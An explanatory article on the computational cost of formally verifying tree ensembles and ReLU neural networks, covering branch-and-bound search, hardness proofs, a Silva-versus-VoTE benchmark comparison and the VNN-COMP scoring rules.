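# Time and memory costs of formally verifying machine learning models, and the effect of parallel search

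## What does a verifier check, and how does it search?

Formal verification of a machine learning model means proving by computer that the model meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, or finding an input that breaks it. The program that does this is called a verifier, and the breaking input is called a counterexample. Demand comes mostly from makers of aircraft, vehicles and medical equipment, who must argue to regulators that a component behaves well on untested inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Tools are now far more capable, but checking one requirement on one network can still take days, according to a team whose benchmark appears in the report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP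 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Time and memory therefore limit which models anyone can verify, and adding processors is the obvious way to reduce the time.

### Trees and networks

Most verification research concerns neural networks, and less concerns tree ensembles. A decision tree passes an input through a series of yes-or-no tests and outputs the value stored at the leaf the input reaches. In the trees that common software libraries train, each test compares one input variable with a threshold. Each leaf therefore corresponds to a box in the input space, and the boxes of one tree fill that space without overlapping. A full tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves.

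A single tree tends to fit its training data too closely, and practitioners therefore add up many. An ensemble of $B$ trees computes

$$f(x) = p\big(t_1(x) + \dots + t_B(x)\big)$$

where $t_i(x)$ is the leaf value from tree $i$ and $p$ is a post-processing step. In a random forest, whose trees each train on a random part of the data, $p$ divides by $B$. In a gradient boosting machine, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, $p$ does nothing or, for a classifier, turns the scores into probabilities. Training differs a great deal between the two, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, point out that once training is over only $p$ distinguishes them, so one verifier can serve both.

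A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. Verifiers most often treat networks that use the activation function ReLU, $\max(0, x)$. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when ReLU replaces the sum with zero. If a verifier can show that a neuron stays in one of these states for every input in the region, the neuron acts as a linear function there. A neuron is unstable if its sum can take either sign in the region, so that both states remain possible. If no neuron is unstable, the network's output is a linear function of the input, and the verifier can find its smallest value by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers.

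### Queries, and the two usual test cases

A query consists of one model, one input region and one property of the output. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, write it as an implication, $P_{in} \Rightarrow P_{out}$: if the input lies in the region, the output satisfies the property. The standard property is local robustness. Take a classifier $f_c$, which picks the class with the highest score, and an input $x$ with the correct label $l$. The classifier is robust at $x$ with margin $\epsilon$ if, for every input $x'$,

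$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f_c(x') = l.$$

The inputs on the left form a box $R$ around $x$. Verifiers usually restate the right-hand side as a question about a minimum. The property holds if

$$\min_{x' \in R} \Big( f_l(x') - \max_{j \neq l} f_j(x') \Big) > 0,$$

that is, if the correct class keeps its lead everywhere in the box. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to attach such a property to a network as extra final layers. The enlarged network has a single output, which is positive for all inputs in the region exactly when the property holds. Robustness is local in a strict sense, since a proof for one box carries no information about any other. Nor could it hold around every possible input, because any classifier with two classes has a boundary between them and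 points next to the boundary fail.

The most familiar robustness queries come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a model receives 784 numbers between 0 and 255 and must name the digit. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, uses a margin of 1 in its experiments, which lets every pixel brighten or darken by about one grey level at once. Each test image yields one query.

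The other recurring case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified has 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs (the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. The time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory determine which network applies. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers.

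The ACAS Xu properties differ from robustness around an image. One of them requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the intruder is far away and much slower, so the region covers a broad range of possible encounters and is not centred on a data point. The competition checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries, and it still ran all of them in 2026. The original training data are not public, so to build a version for trees, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, sampled the published networks and trained gradient boosting machines on the outputs.

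### Proof, testing, and the vocabulary of cost

Testing runs the model on chosen inputs. Trying every possible input would be as good as a proof, but here there are far too many. Even if each MNIST pixel could take only two values inside the box, the box would contain $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$. For ACAS Xu, earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient, since the inputs vary continuously and a fault may lie between the simulated ones. Exhaustive verification covers the whole region by reasoning about many inputs at once, as sets.

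A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every query given enough time and memory. SobolBox, a small tool from the 2026 competition, is unsound, as its developer states. It samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found do not violate it, but the search may have missed a worse input. SuperSimple, another small tool from that competition, is incomplete because it computes guaranteed bounds on the output and returns "unknown" whenever they are too loose to decide the query.

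A verifier that is sound in theory may not be sound in practice, because the theory assumes exact real numbers and computers round. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, is sound in theory, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and so has no strict guarantee. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. To catch verifiers that answer wrongly, one benchmark in the 2026 competition uses 100 networks built from logical formulas whose answers the organisers already know.

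A complete verifier eventually reaches an answer, but it may take too long to be useful. Experimenters therefore set a timeout, stop the verifier if it hasn't finished by then, and count the query as unsolved. Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish, regardless of how many processors are running, while CPU time is the total time that all the processors spend working. For example, 32 cores busy for 10 seconds use 10 seconds of wall-clock time and 320 seconds of CPU time. Peak memory is the largest amount in use at any moment of the run. The later study by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measures wall-clock time and peak memory with the same standard Unix utility, whose memory figure excludes anything the system has moved to disk.

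### The loop, and how VoTE runs it

Complete verifiers for both trees and networks search by branch and bound. The verifier computes limits that the model's output cannot exceed anywhere in the region. The region passes if these limits guarantee the property and fails if they rule it out. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and repeats the procedure on the parts, where the limits are usually tighter.

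VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), the tool of Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, has one of the shortest versions. It takes a set of trees $F$, a region $R$ and a property checker $c$. In slightly simplified form:

```
VoTE(F, R, c)
1   Y ← limits on the ensemble's output over R
2   answer ← c(R, Y)
3   if answer is Pass, return True
4   if answer is Fail, return False
5   pick a tree T from F
6   for every leaf box X of T:
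        call VoTE(F without T, R ∩ X, c)
    return True if all these calls return True
```

Line 1 takes little computation. The verifier finds the smallest and largest leaf values of each tree, adds up the smallest values for a lower limit and the largest for an upper limit, and applies $p$ to both. The model's output always lies within these limits, because each tree's output lies between its smallest and largest leaf values and $p$ preserves order. But the limits can be too wide, because the extreme leaves of two trees may lie in boxes that have no input in common.

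In line 2, the checker compares the limits with the property. For robustness, it returns Pass if the correct label is the only class that could be predicted, Fail if the correct label could not be predicted anywhere in the region, and Unsure if both outcomes remain possible. Lines 3 and 4 end the call if the result is Pass or Fail. Because the checker is a separate component, a user can replace robustness with an ACAS Xu property without changing the search.

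Lines 5 and 6 use the boxes of the chosen tree to split $R$ into pieces. Within each piece, that tree has a single known output, so the call on the piece can drop it from $F$. The implementation takes trees in the order the model file lists them. It visits the smallest pieces of a region first, as the 2019 version did. This order was meant to find empty pieces sooner, and its measured time savings in the 2019 version were between 4 and 91 percent for trees of depth 10 or more.

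When $F$ is empty, every tree has contributed exactly one leaf and the lower and upper limits coincide, so the checker always reaches a definite answer and the algorithm is complete. It also means that calls never nest deeper than the number of trees, which keeps memory use low. Running time, however, can grow exponentially with the number of trees, because in the worst case the search visits every combination of one leaf per tree.

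The abstraction-refinement version added lines 1 to 4 to an older tool that enumerated all combinations some input can reach. In experiments on MNIST, with changes confined to a sliding window of 5 by 5 pixels, the limits cut the time for a random forest of 50 trees of depth 5 from 21,041 seconds to 91, a factor of about 230. For a gradient boosting machine of the same size, they cut it from 122 seconds to 90. Bounding saves time when it cuts off large parts of the search, and there was much less to cut in the gradient boosting machine.

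### Two trees by hand

In a small example of the cutting, a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 10, and two trees with three leaves each. The property is that the sum of the two trees' outputs is above zero.

Tree 1 outputs 5 if $x_1 \le 4$ (leaf A). Otherwise it outputs 1 if $x_2 \le 5$ (leaf B) and 4 if $x_2 > 5$ (leaf C).

Tree 2 outputs −2 if $x_2 > 7$ (leaf R). Otherwise it outputs −3 if $x_1 \le 3$ (leaf P) and 1 if $x_1 > 3$ (leaf Q).

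There are nine pairs of leaves. Over the whole region tree 1 lies between 1 and 5 and tree 2 between −3 and 1, so the sum lies between −2 and 6. The checker is unsure, and the verifier opens tree 1:

| Piece | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1 \le 4$ | 5 | −3 to 1 | 2 to 6 | Pass |
| B: $x_1 > 4$, $x_2 \le 5$ | 1 | −3 to 1 | −2 to 2 | Unsure |
| C: $x_1 > 4$, $x_2 > 5$ | 4 | −3 to 1 | 1 to 5 | Pass |

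Pieces A and C pass without a look inside tree 2, which disposes of six pairs. In piece B the verifier opens tree 2. Leaf P needs $x_1 \le 3$, but the piece has $x_1 > 4$, so no input reaches the pair. Leaf R needs $x_2 > 7$ where the piece has $x_2 \le 5$, and that pair is empty too. Only leaf Q remains, with a sum of exactly 2, and the property holds. Of the nine pairs the verifier has evaluated one. (A more careful bound, which counts only the leaves that a piece can reach, would have settled B at once, at the price of more work for each bound.)

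If leaf B is changed from 1 to −2, the limits for piece B become −5 and −1. Both are below zero, so the verifier returns Fail before opening tree 2. Any input in the piece is a counterexample, for instance $x_1 = 6$, $x_2 = 2$, where the trees give −2 and 1. The verifier can then stop without checking piece C.

### Splitting a ReLU network

A ReLU network has no leaves to define the pieces, so the verifier must choose how to split the problem. Bunel and colleagues describe a loop that keeps a list of open subproblems. The property is first built into the network, so that a positive output means the property holds for that input. The loop takes a subproblem from the list, splits it, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the smallest output in each part. If the lower bound is above zero, the part contains no counterexample and the loop discards it. If the upper bound is below zero, a counterexample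 exists and the search ends. Otherwise, the part goes back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

The lower bound on the minimum is harder to get than the upper bound. Running the network on any single input gives an upper bound, so a quick search for bad inputs is enough. The lower bound must hold for infinitely many inputs, so verifiers compute it by bound propagation, which passes guaranteed limits through the network layer by layer, or by solving a linear program that encloses the network's behaviour.

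In the running example of Bunel and colleagues, a network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2. One neuron computes $a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, another computes $b = \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$, and the output is $y = -a - b$. The property to verify is $y > -5$. Interval arithmetic bounds both sums between −4 and 4, so $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 4, and $y$ lies between −8 and 0. Since −8 is below −5, these bounds don't settle whether the property holds. Both neurons are unstable because each sum can be negative or positive.

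The verifier can split on a neuron's sign. If $a$ is inactive, $a = 0$ and $b$ is at most 4, so $y \ge -4$ and the case passes. If $a$ is active, $x_1 + x_2$ is not negative, which forces $b$ to zero, and again $y \ge -4$. These two subproblems are enough as long as the bounding method applies the condition on $x_1 + x_2$ to the second neuron.

The verifier can instead split an input range. Halving the range of $x_1$ at zero gives two boxes, and interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −6 on $y$ in each. Halving the range of $x_2$ as well gives four boxes, and the bound rises to −4 in each, so all four pass.

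A tighter bound would have made any split unnecessary. Between −4 and 4, ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its end points, so $a \le (x_1 + x_2 + 4)/2$ and $b \le (-x_1 - x_2 + 4)/2$. Adding these inequalities cancels the inputs and gives $a + b \le 4$. Bunel and colleagues describe an earlier verifier, Planet, that settles the example this way before its search begins. Tighter bounds mean fewer subproblems but more time on each, a trade-off every verifier designer faces. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines fast bound propagation with branch and bound, and for smaller networks it can also call a slower, more exact solver.

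Whether it is better to split on an input range or a neuron depends mainly on the number of inputs. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, halving one range shrinks the region noticeably and fixes many neurons in one state, and Wu and colleagues find that simply halving the widest range works reasonably well. With 784 pixels, halving one pixel's range hardly changes the bounds. Splitting on a neuron fixes its state directly, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that this is far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs. It can also fix other neurons in later layers. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed all the rest.

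## Why can verification take exponential time?

A query with $u$ unstable neurons has up to $2^u$ sign patterns. Each pattern sets every unstable neuron to active or inactive and leaves one linear program to solve. If a verifier must split on a tenth of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, it faces up to $2^{30}$ patterns, about a billion, and each further neuron doubles that number.

An ensemble of $B$ decision trees with $k$ leaves each has up to $k^B$ combinations of one leaf per tree. For 25 trees of depth 5, that is up to $32^{25}$, or about $4 \times 10^{37}$, combinations. Checking them all at a million per second would take about $10^{24}$ years.

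A problem can have exponentially many cases and still be solved quickly. A linear program with $n$ variables can have $2^n$ corners, yet good algorithms find the best corner in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the problem's size. Branch and bound also skips most cases when its bounds are tight. But complexity theory makes it very unlikely that any verification method can always skip enough cases to finish in polynomial time. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and no one has found a way to do that for any of them.

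### A logic puzzle inside a model

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

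The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate a known hard problem into it, in this case 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause offers three alternatives, for instance "$X_1$ is true, or $X_2$ is false, or $X_3$ is true". If any such formula can be translated into a model and a property, with a counterexample exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, then a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT.

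The translation is easiest for trees, and *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives it in a few lines. Input $x_i$ stands for variable $X_i$, which is true if $x_i > 0.5$. Each of the $m$ clauses becomes a small tree with three tests and four leaves. In the tree for the clause above, only the path $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.5$, $x_3 \le 0.5$ violates the clause. The leaf at the end of that path has the value $-m$, and the other three have the value 1.

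An input that satisfies every clause makes the ensemble output $m$. An input that violates at least one clause gets at most $-m + (m - 1) = -1$. So if the property is that the output never exceeds zero, its counterexamples are exactly the satisfying assignments. Running the ensemble once is enough to check a counterexample, so the problem is also in NP, and finding a counterexample is NP-complete. The trees in this construction are tiny. The query is hard because many trees test the same variables, and values that satisfy one tree's clause can violate another's.

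For ReLU networks, Katz and colleagues published the corresponding claim together with their verifier. A clause with alternatives $q_1, q_2, q_3$, each 0 or 1, becomes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one alternative holds and 0 if none does. A variable that the clause wants false enters as $1 - x$. The sum of all the clause outputs is $m$ exactly when every clause holds.

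Unlike the trees, however, this network responds to fractions. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are all $1/3$, the clause outputs 1 although no alternative is true. Katz and colleagues therefore added a component for each input that computes $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ for a very small $\epsilon$, and required the result to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$. They intended this to admit only inputs within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1. It admits every input between 0 and 1, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out. For instance, $x = 2\epsilon$ gives 0 and passes. Their replacement computes

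$$\max(0, \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0, x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12,$$

which is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and nowhere else.

The original proof had a second gap. Its argument that the problem is in NP relied on guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but set no limit on how many digits the counterexample might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which reduces the problem to a linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a moderate number of digits, so the claim of NP-completeness still holds.

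They also trace the difficulty to the ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can try all combinations of their states in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Without ReLUs, verification reduces to linear programming. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses this fact to separate questions about inputs from questions about uncertain weights. Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and separately for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

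### Proving is the complementary problem

These results concern the search for a counterexample. Verification requires proving that none exists, which swaps the yes and no answers. Swapping the answers to an NP problem gives a coNP problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any region that is not flat.

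For a complete verifier, asking whether a property holds is as hard in the worst case as asking whether a counterexample exists, because a polynomial-time method for answering one question would also answer the other. A counterexample is a single input that can be checked by running the model once, whereas a branch-and-bound proof consists of all the subproblems and their bounds, and can be exponentially large. No known form of proof is always short and quick to check. If one existed, NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. The search can end before covering the whole region only if the property is false.

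### Why few inputs help

The 3-SAT constructions need one input for each variable in the formula, so we can conclude little from them about ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. When a network has few inputs, most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs do not occur for any input.

In the two-tree example of the previous section, three of the nine leaf pairs were impossible because their boxes did not overlap. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) represent such overlaps as a graph. Each leaf that the input region can reach is a point, and a line joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a common part. (This is not true of circles, since three circles can overlap in pairs and leave a gap in the middle.) A combination of leaves is therefore possible exactly when a line joins every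 two of its leaves, which makes it a clique of the graph. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same correspondence.

Few inputs limit the number of these cliques, and a direct count shows by how much. A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 tests, so 25 such trees have at most 775. If $s_i$ of the tests compare input $i$ with a threshold, they cut its range into at most $s_i + 1$ intervals, and the thresholds of all the inputs together form a grid with

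$$(s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1)\cdots(s_d + 1)$$

cells. Within a cell, no test changes its answer, and the ensemble's output is constant. With five inputs the product is largest if each has 155 thresholds, which gives $156^5$, or about $9 \times 10^{10}$ cells. The computer that needed $10^{24}$ years for the leaf combinations could check these in 26 hours. Thresholds outside the input region don't count, so a small region may contain far fewer cells.

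With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the grid is no help. All 775 tests could concern different pixels, which allows $2^{775}$ cells, vastly more than the $32^{25}$ leaf combinations. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers both situations. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ inputs, exact verification takes time of the order of

$$\min\{\, n^K,\ (2Kn)^d \,\}.$$

Verifying a tree ensemble takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of inputs is fixed. Verifying a single tree takes time proportional to its size.

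For a network with one hidden layer, hyperplanes take the place of thresholds. The inputs at which a neuron's sum is exactly zero form a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane in general. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight sign patterns of three neurons never occurs. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ hyperplanes create at most

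$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

pieces, which for fixed $d$ grows like $n^d$. For 300 neurons and five inputs the sum is about $2 \times 10^{10}$. The number of sign patterns is $2^{300}$, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Arranging the neurons in several layers raises this limit. Within each piece that the first layer creates, the input to each second-layer neuron is a linear function of the network's input, so the second layer cuts the piece again with its own hyperplanes. Each later layer cuts the resulting pieces in the same way. If the 300 neurons form six layers of 50, each layer can divide every existing piece into about 2.4 million parts, and the limit rises to about $2 \times 10^{38}$.

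| Model with five inputs | Combinations on paper | Upper limit on pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 25 trees of depth 5 | $4 \times 10^{37}$ | $9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 300 ReLUs in one layer | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50 | $2 \times 10^{90}$ | $2 \times 10^{38}$ |

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm that this count suggests, which lists the pieces layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. With $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, its running time is $n^{hd}$ times a polynomial in the size of the query. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the depth and number of inputs are fixed, but the exponent $hd$ is 30 for a network like ACAS Xu.

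### Could a better method avoid the large exponent?

When the number of inputs $d$ is fixed, a problem can be solved in polynomial time in two different senses. The running time may depend on $d$ only through a factor in front, as in $2^d N^2$, where $N$ is the size of the query, or $d$ may be in the exponent of $N$, as in $N^d$. With $d = 5$ and $N = 300$, the first expression is about 3 million and the second about 2.4 trillion, and the gap widens as $N$ grows. Computer scientists call problems of the first kind fixed-parameter tractable.

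Froese and colleagues show that ReLU verification is very probably not of the first kind, even with one hidden layer. They start from a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours and ask whether it contains a group of nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another by edges. Their network has one input per colour, and the input's value selects a node of that colour. Each node has its own whole number, and the network adds at most 1 to its output for each input that is close to the number of a node of its colour. No two pairs of nodes have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies the pair they select. For each pair of colours, the network adds at most 1 more if an edge joins the two selected nodes. The output can reach its maximum, $k + k(k-1)/2$, only if the graph contains such a group.

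The network needs three neurons for every node and every edge, but only $k$ inputs however large the graph is. This improves on the 3-SAT constructions because the difficulty of the graph problem now depends on the number of inputs. If verification were fixed-parameter tractable, the graph problem would be too, contrary to a standard assumption of the field. A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, holds that no method solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. If this hypothesis is true, no verifier can handle every network with one hidden layer in time $N^{o(d)}$, even if that bound is multiplied by any function of $d$. A method that took time $N^{d/10}$ would still be possible, and would be an enormous gain in practice, but the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$.

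Depth has a similar effect. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input. The proof uses a network whose first layers extract the digits of the input one by one, so that one long number can encode many choices. This can't happen in tree ensembles, because every test, at any depth, compares an original input with a constant. An ensemble with one input and $s$ tests in total therefore divides the input range into at most $s + 1$ cells.

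Froese and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's largest output within any constant factor. Incomplete verifiers run in polynomial time because they don't guarantee how close their bounds are to the true values, while a complete verifier's search can take exponential time.

### What the worst case leaves open about trained models

An NP-hardness theorem applies to methods that must work on every model. It does not identify which models are hard to verify, or how large a model must be before verification becomes hard. The models in the proofs were built to encode logical formulas and graphs, not produced by training. Right after their proof, Kantchelian and colleagues noted that the ensembles produced by common training methods might be easy to verify in practice. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, proves that verifying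 an ensemble's robustness over a box takes only polynomial time if the thresholds of different trees are far enough apart.

The proofs also assume exact numbers of any length. This matters most for the result about a single input, because an input stored as a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a tester could try them all.

One might still suspect that hard networks depend on delicate coincidences among their weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests this idea mathematically by adding a small random error to every weight and constant of a network. The construction starts from 3-SAT formulas with $m$ clauses in which either some assignment satisfies all the clauses or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds of formula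 apart is already NP-hard. A network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause (plus one inactive ReLU for technical reasons) has the largest output

$$\frac{m - v}{3},$$

where $v$ is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can violate. The two cases therefore differ by at least $m/30$, and a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of $m/60$ on each side.

The effect of the noise also grows with $m$, but more slowly than the margin if the noise is small enough. For weights between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. If a verifier ran in expected polynomial time on every network after such noise was added, it would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, which few researchers think possible.

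This rules out one general reason for optimism about verifying trained networks, that random weights alone make verification easy. Soltanalian explicitly says that it does not show trained networks are hard to verify, and that noise may still help a particular verifier.

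## How can the cost of verifiers be compared fairly?

Researchers have to run verifiers on a particular trained model to learn how much time and memory verifying it takes. The results depend on the algorithm, but also on the models, the timeout, the machine, the tool's settings, and even how time is measured. Around 2020, two teams compared the same two tree verifiers and ranked them in opposite orders.

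### Silva and VoTE on the same models

Ranzato and Zanella published the tree verifier Silva in 2020, with running times for several such tools. In their results, Silva was faster than VoTE, although the two search in much the same way. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who develop VoTE, objected in 2021 that the models, timeouts and metrics had differed from tool to tool, and that nobody had measured memory. They repeated the comparison under the same conditions for each tool.

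For the models they took the Silva team's own random forests and gradient boosting machines, trained on MNIST. Each tool has its own file format, so they wrote a converter. To check it, they converted every model $F$ to VoTE's format and back again, and compared the result with the original:

$$F = \mathrm{conv}^{-1}(\mathrm{conv}(F)).$$

A converter that lost a leaf or rounded a threshold would normally fail this test. But a round trip cannot show whether both tools treat the numbers the same way, and here they did not. Silva stores 32-bit integers in the leaves and scales them to 64-bit floating-point numbers during the analysis, whereas VoTE takes floating-point numbers from the start. If the integers count training images per class, a leaf with 30 threes and 10 eights becomes (0.75, 0.25), and so does a leaf with 3 threes and 1 eight. Without the scaling, the first leaf would have ten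 times the weight of the second, and the two tools would verify different models. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added the scaling step to VoTE's input, and the check then showed no discrepancy in any model.

Both tools print their own running times but measure them differently. The team therefore started each tool with the external utility GNU time and took wall-clock time and peak memory from that. Each of the 10,500 or so test images gave one query, with a margin of 1 and a timeout of 60 seconds, the limit from the earlier Silva study. On a single processor core, the whole test set took:

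| Model | Trees | Depth | Time, Silva (s) | Time, VoTE (s) | Memory, Silva (MB) | Memory, VoTE (MB) | Unsolved, Silva | Unsolved, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 254 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 51 | 21 | 4,479 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 50 | 5 | 1,680 | 1,234 | 52,745 | 67 | 9 | 6 |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 | 4,101 | 51,344 | 127 | 33 | 20 |
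| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 | 7,860 | 51,328 | 68 | 91 | 84 |
| Gradient boosting | 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 81 | 141 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 69 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 75 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 823 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 100 | 10 | 136 | 83 | 9,591 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient boosting | 150 | 10 | 7,745 | 6,795 | 34,589 | 231 | 73 | 68 |

VoTE was faster than Silva on eight of the ten models and equally fast on the other two, which reversed the published ranking. It used more memory than Silva on only one model, a small gradient boosting machine. On the forest of 75 trees, VoTE was 1.2 times faster and used 755 times less memory. Where both tools solved the same number of images, they found the same number robust.

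Each team's own tool performed best in its measurements, so large gaps are more convincing than small ones. A 1.2-fold difference in time could easily disappear with other models or another timeout, while a 755-fold difference in memory is very unlikely to.

Equal totals don't prove that both tools are right, either. Another Linköping comparison of Silva and VoTE, *Formal Verification of Machine Learning Models*, found that the tools gave different robustness results for some models, which led to the discovery of bugs in both.

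### The rules of the annual contest

Neural network verifiers have had an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the latest rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent, so the contest compares what different algorithms achieve for the same money. One machine has 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and no graphics processor (GPU). Another has 32 virtual processors, 128 GB and a GPU, and the third has 8 virtual processors, 61 GB and an older GPU.

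A benchmark in the contest is a set of related queries. Its proposer sets the timeouts, which may total at most six hours. The 186 ACAS Xu queries therefore get 116 seconds each, and the 1,080 queries in a language-processing benchmark get 20 seconds each. These limits reflect the organisers' computing budget, and an aircraft maker with one network to certify could wait much longer.

With timeouts this short, a tool's startup time matters. The organisers run every tool on trivial networks, take its shortest run as its overhead, and adjust its timeouts accordingly. In 2025 the overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Without the correction, NNV would have had less than 6 seconds of a 20-second timeout left for verification.

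A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" counts as zero. A tool that guesses gains on average only if

$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0,$$

that is, if it guesses right with a probability $p$ above 15/16, or about 94 percent. Earlier editions also gave a bonus for speed, but the 2025 edition dropped it. An ACAS Xu proof after one second now earns as much as a proof after 115, so the final ranking mostly reflects how many queries a tool can settle before the timeout.

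The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. Suppose tool A solves 1,000 queries of a large benchmark and 20 of a small one, while tool B solves 900 and 40. A solves more queries in total, 1,020 to 940, but B wins by 190 points to 150, because A scores 100 and 50 while B scores 90 and 100. The scaling stops large benchmarks from deciding the contest, but it also makes a single query in a small benchmark worth far more than one in a large benchmark.

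### When two tools disagree

For most queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample and count the proof as wrong if the output breaks the property. In 2025, differences in how hardware rounds numbers affected this test, so a counterexample could break the property on one machine and narrowly fail to break it on another.

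Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples within $10^{-6}$ of breaking the property. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place between the two sets, because NNV scored 796 points without the tolerance and 697 with it, while nnenum stayed at about 740.

A tolerance can also lead to a penalty for a correct answer. Suppose a property requires the output to stay above zero, and the smallest output in the region is 0.0000005, so the property holds. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the input that produces this output still passes as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the property loses 150 points.

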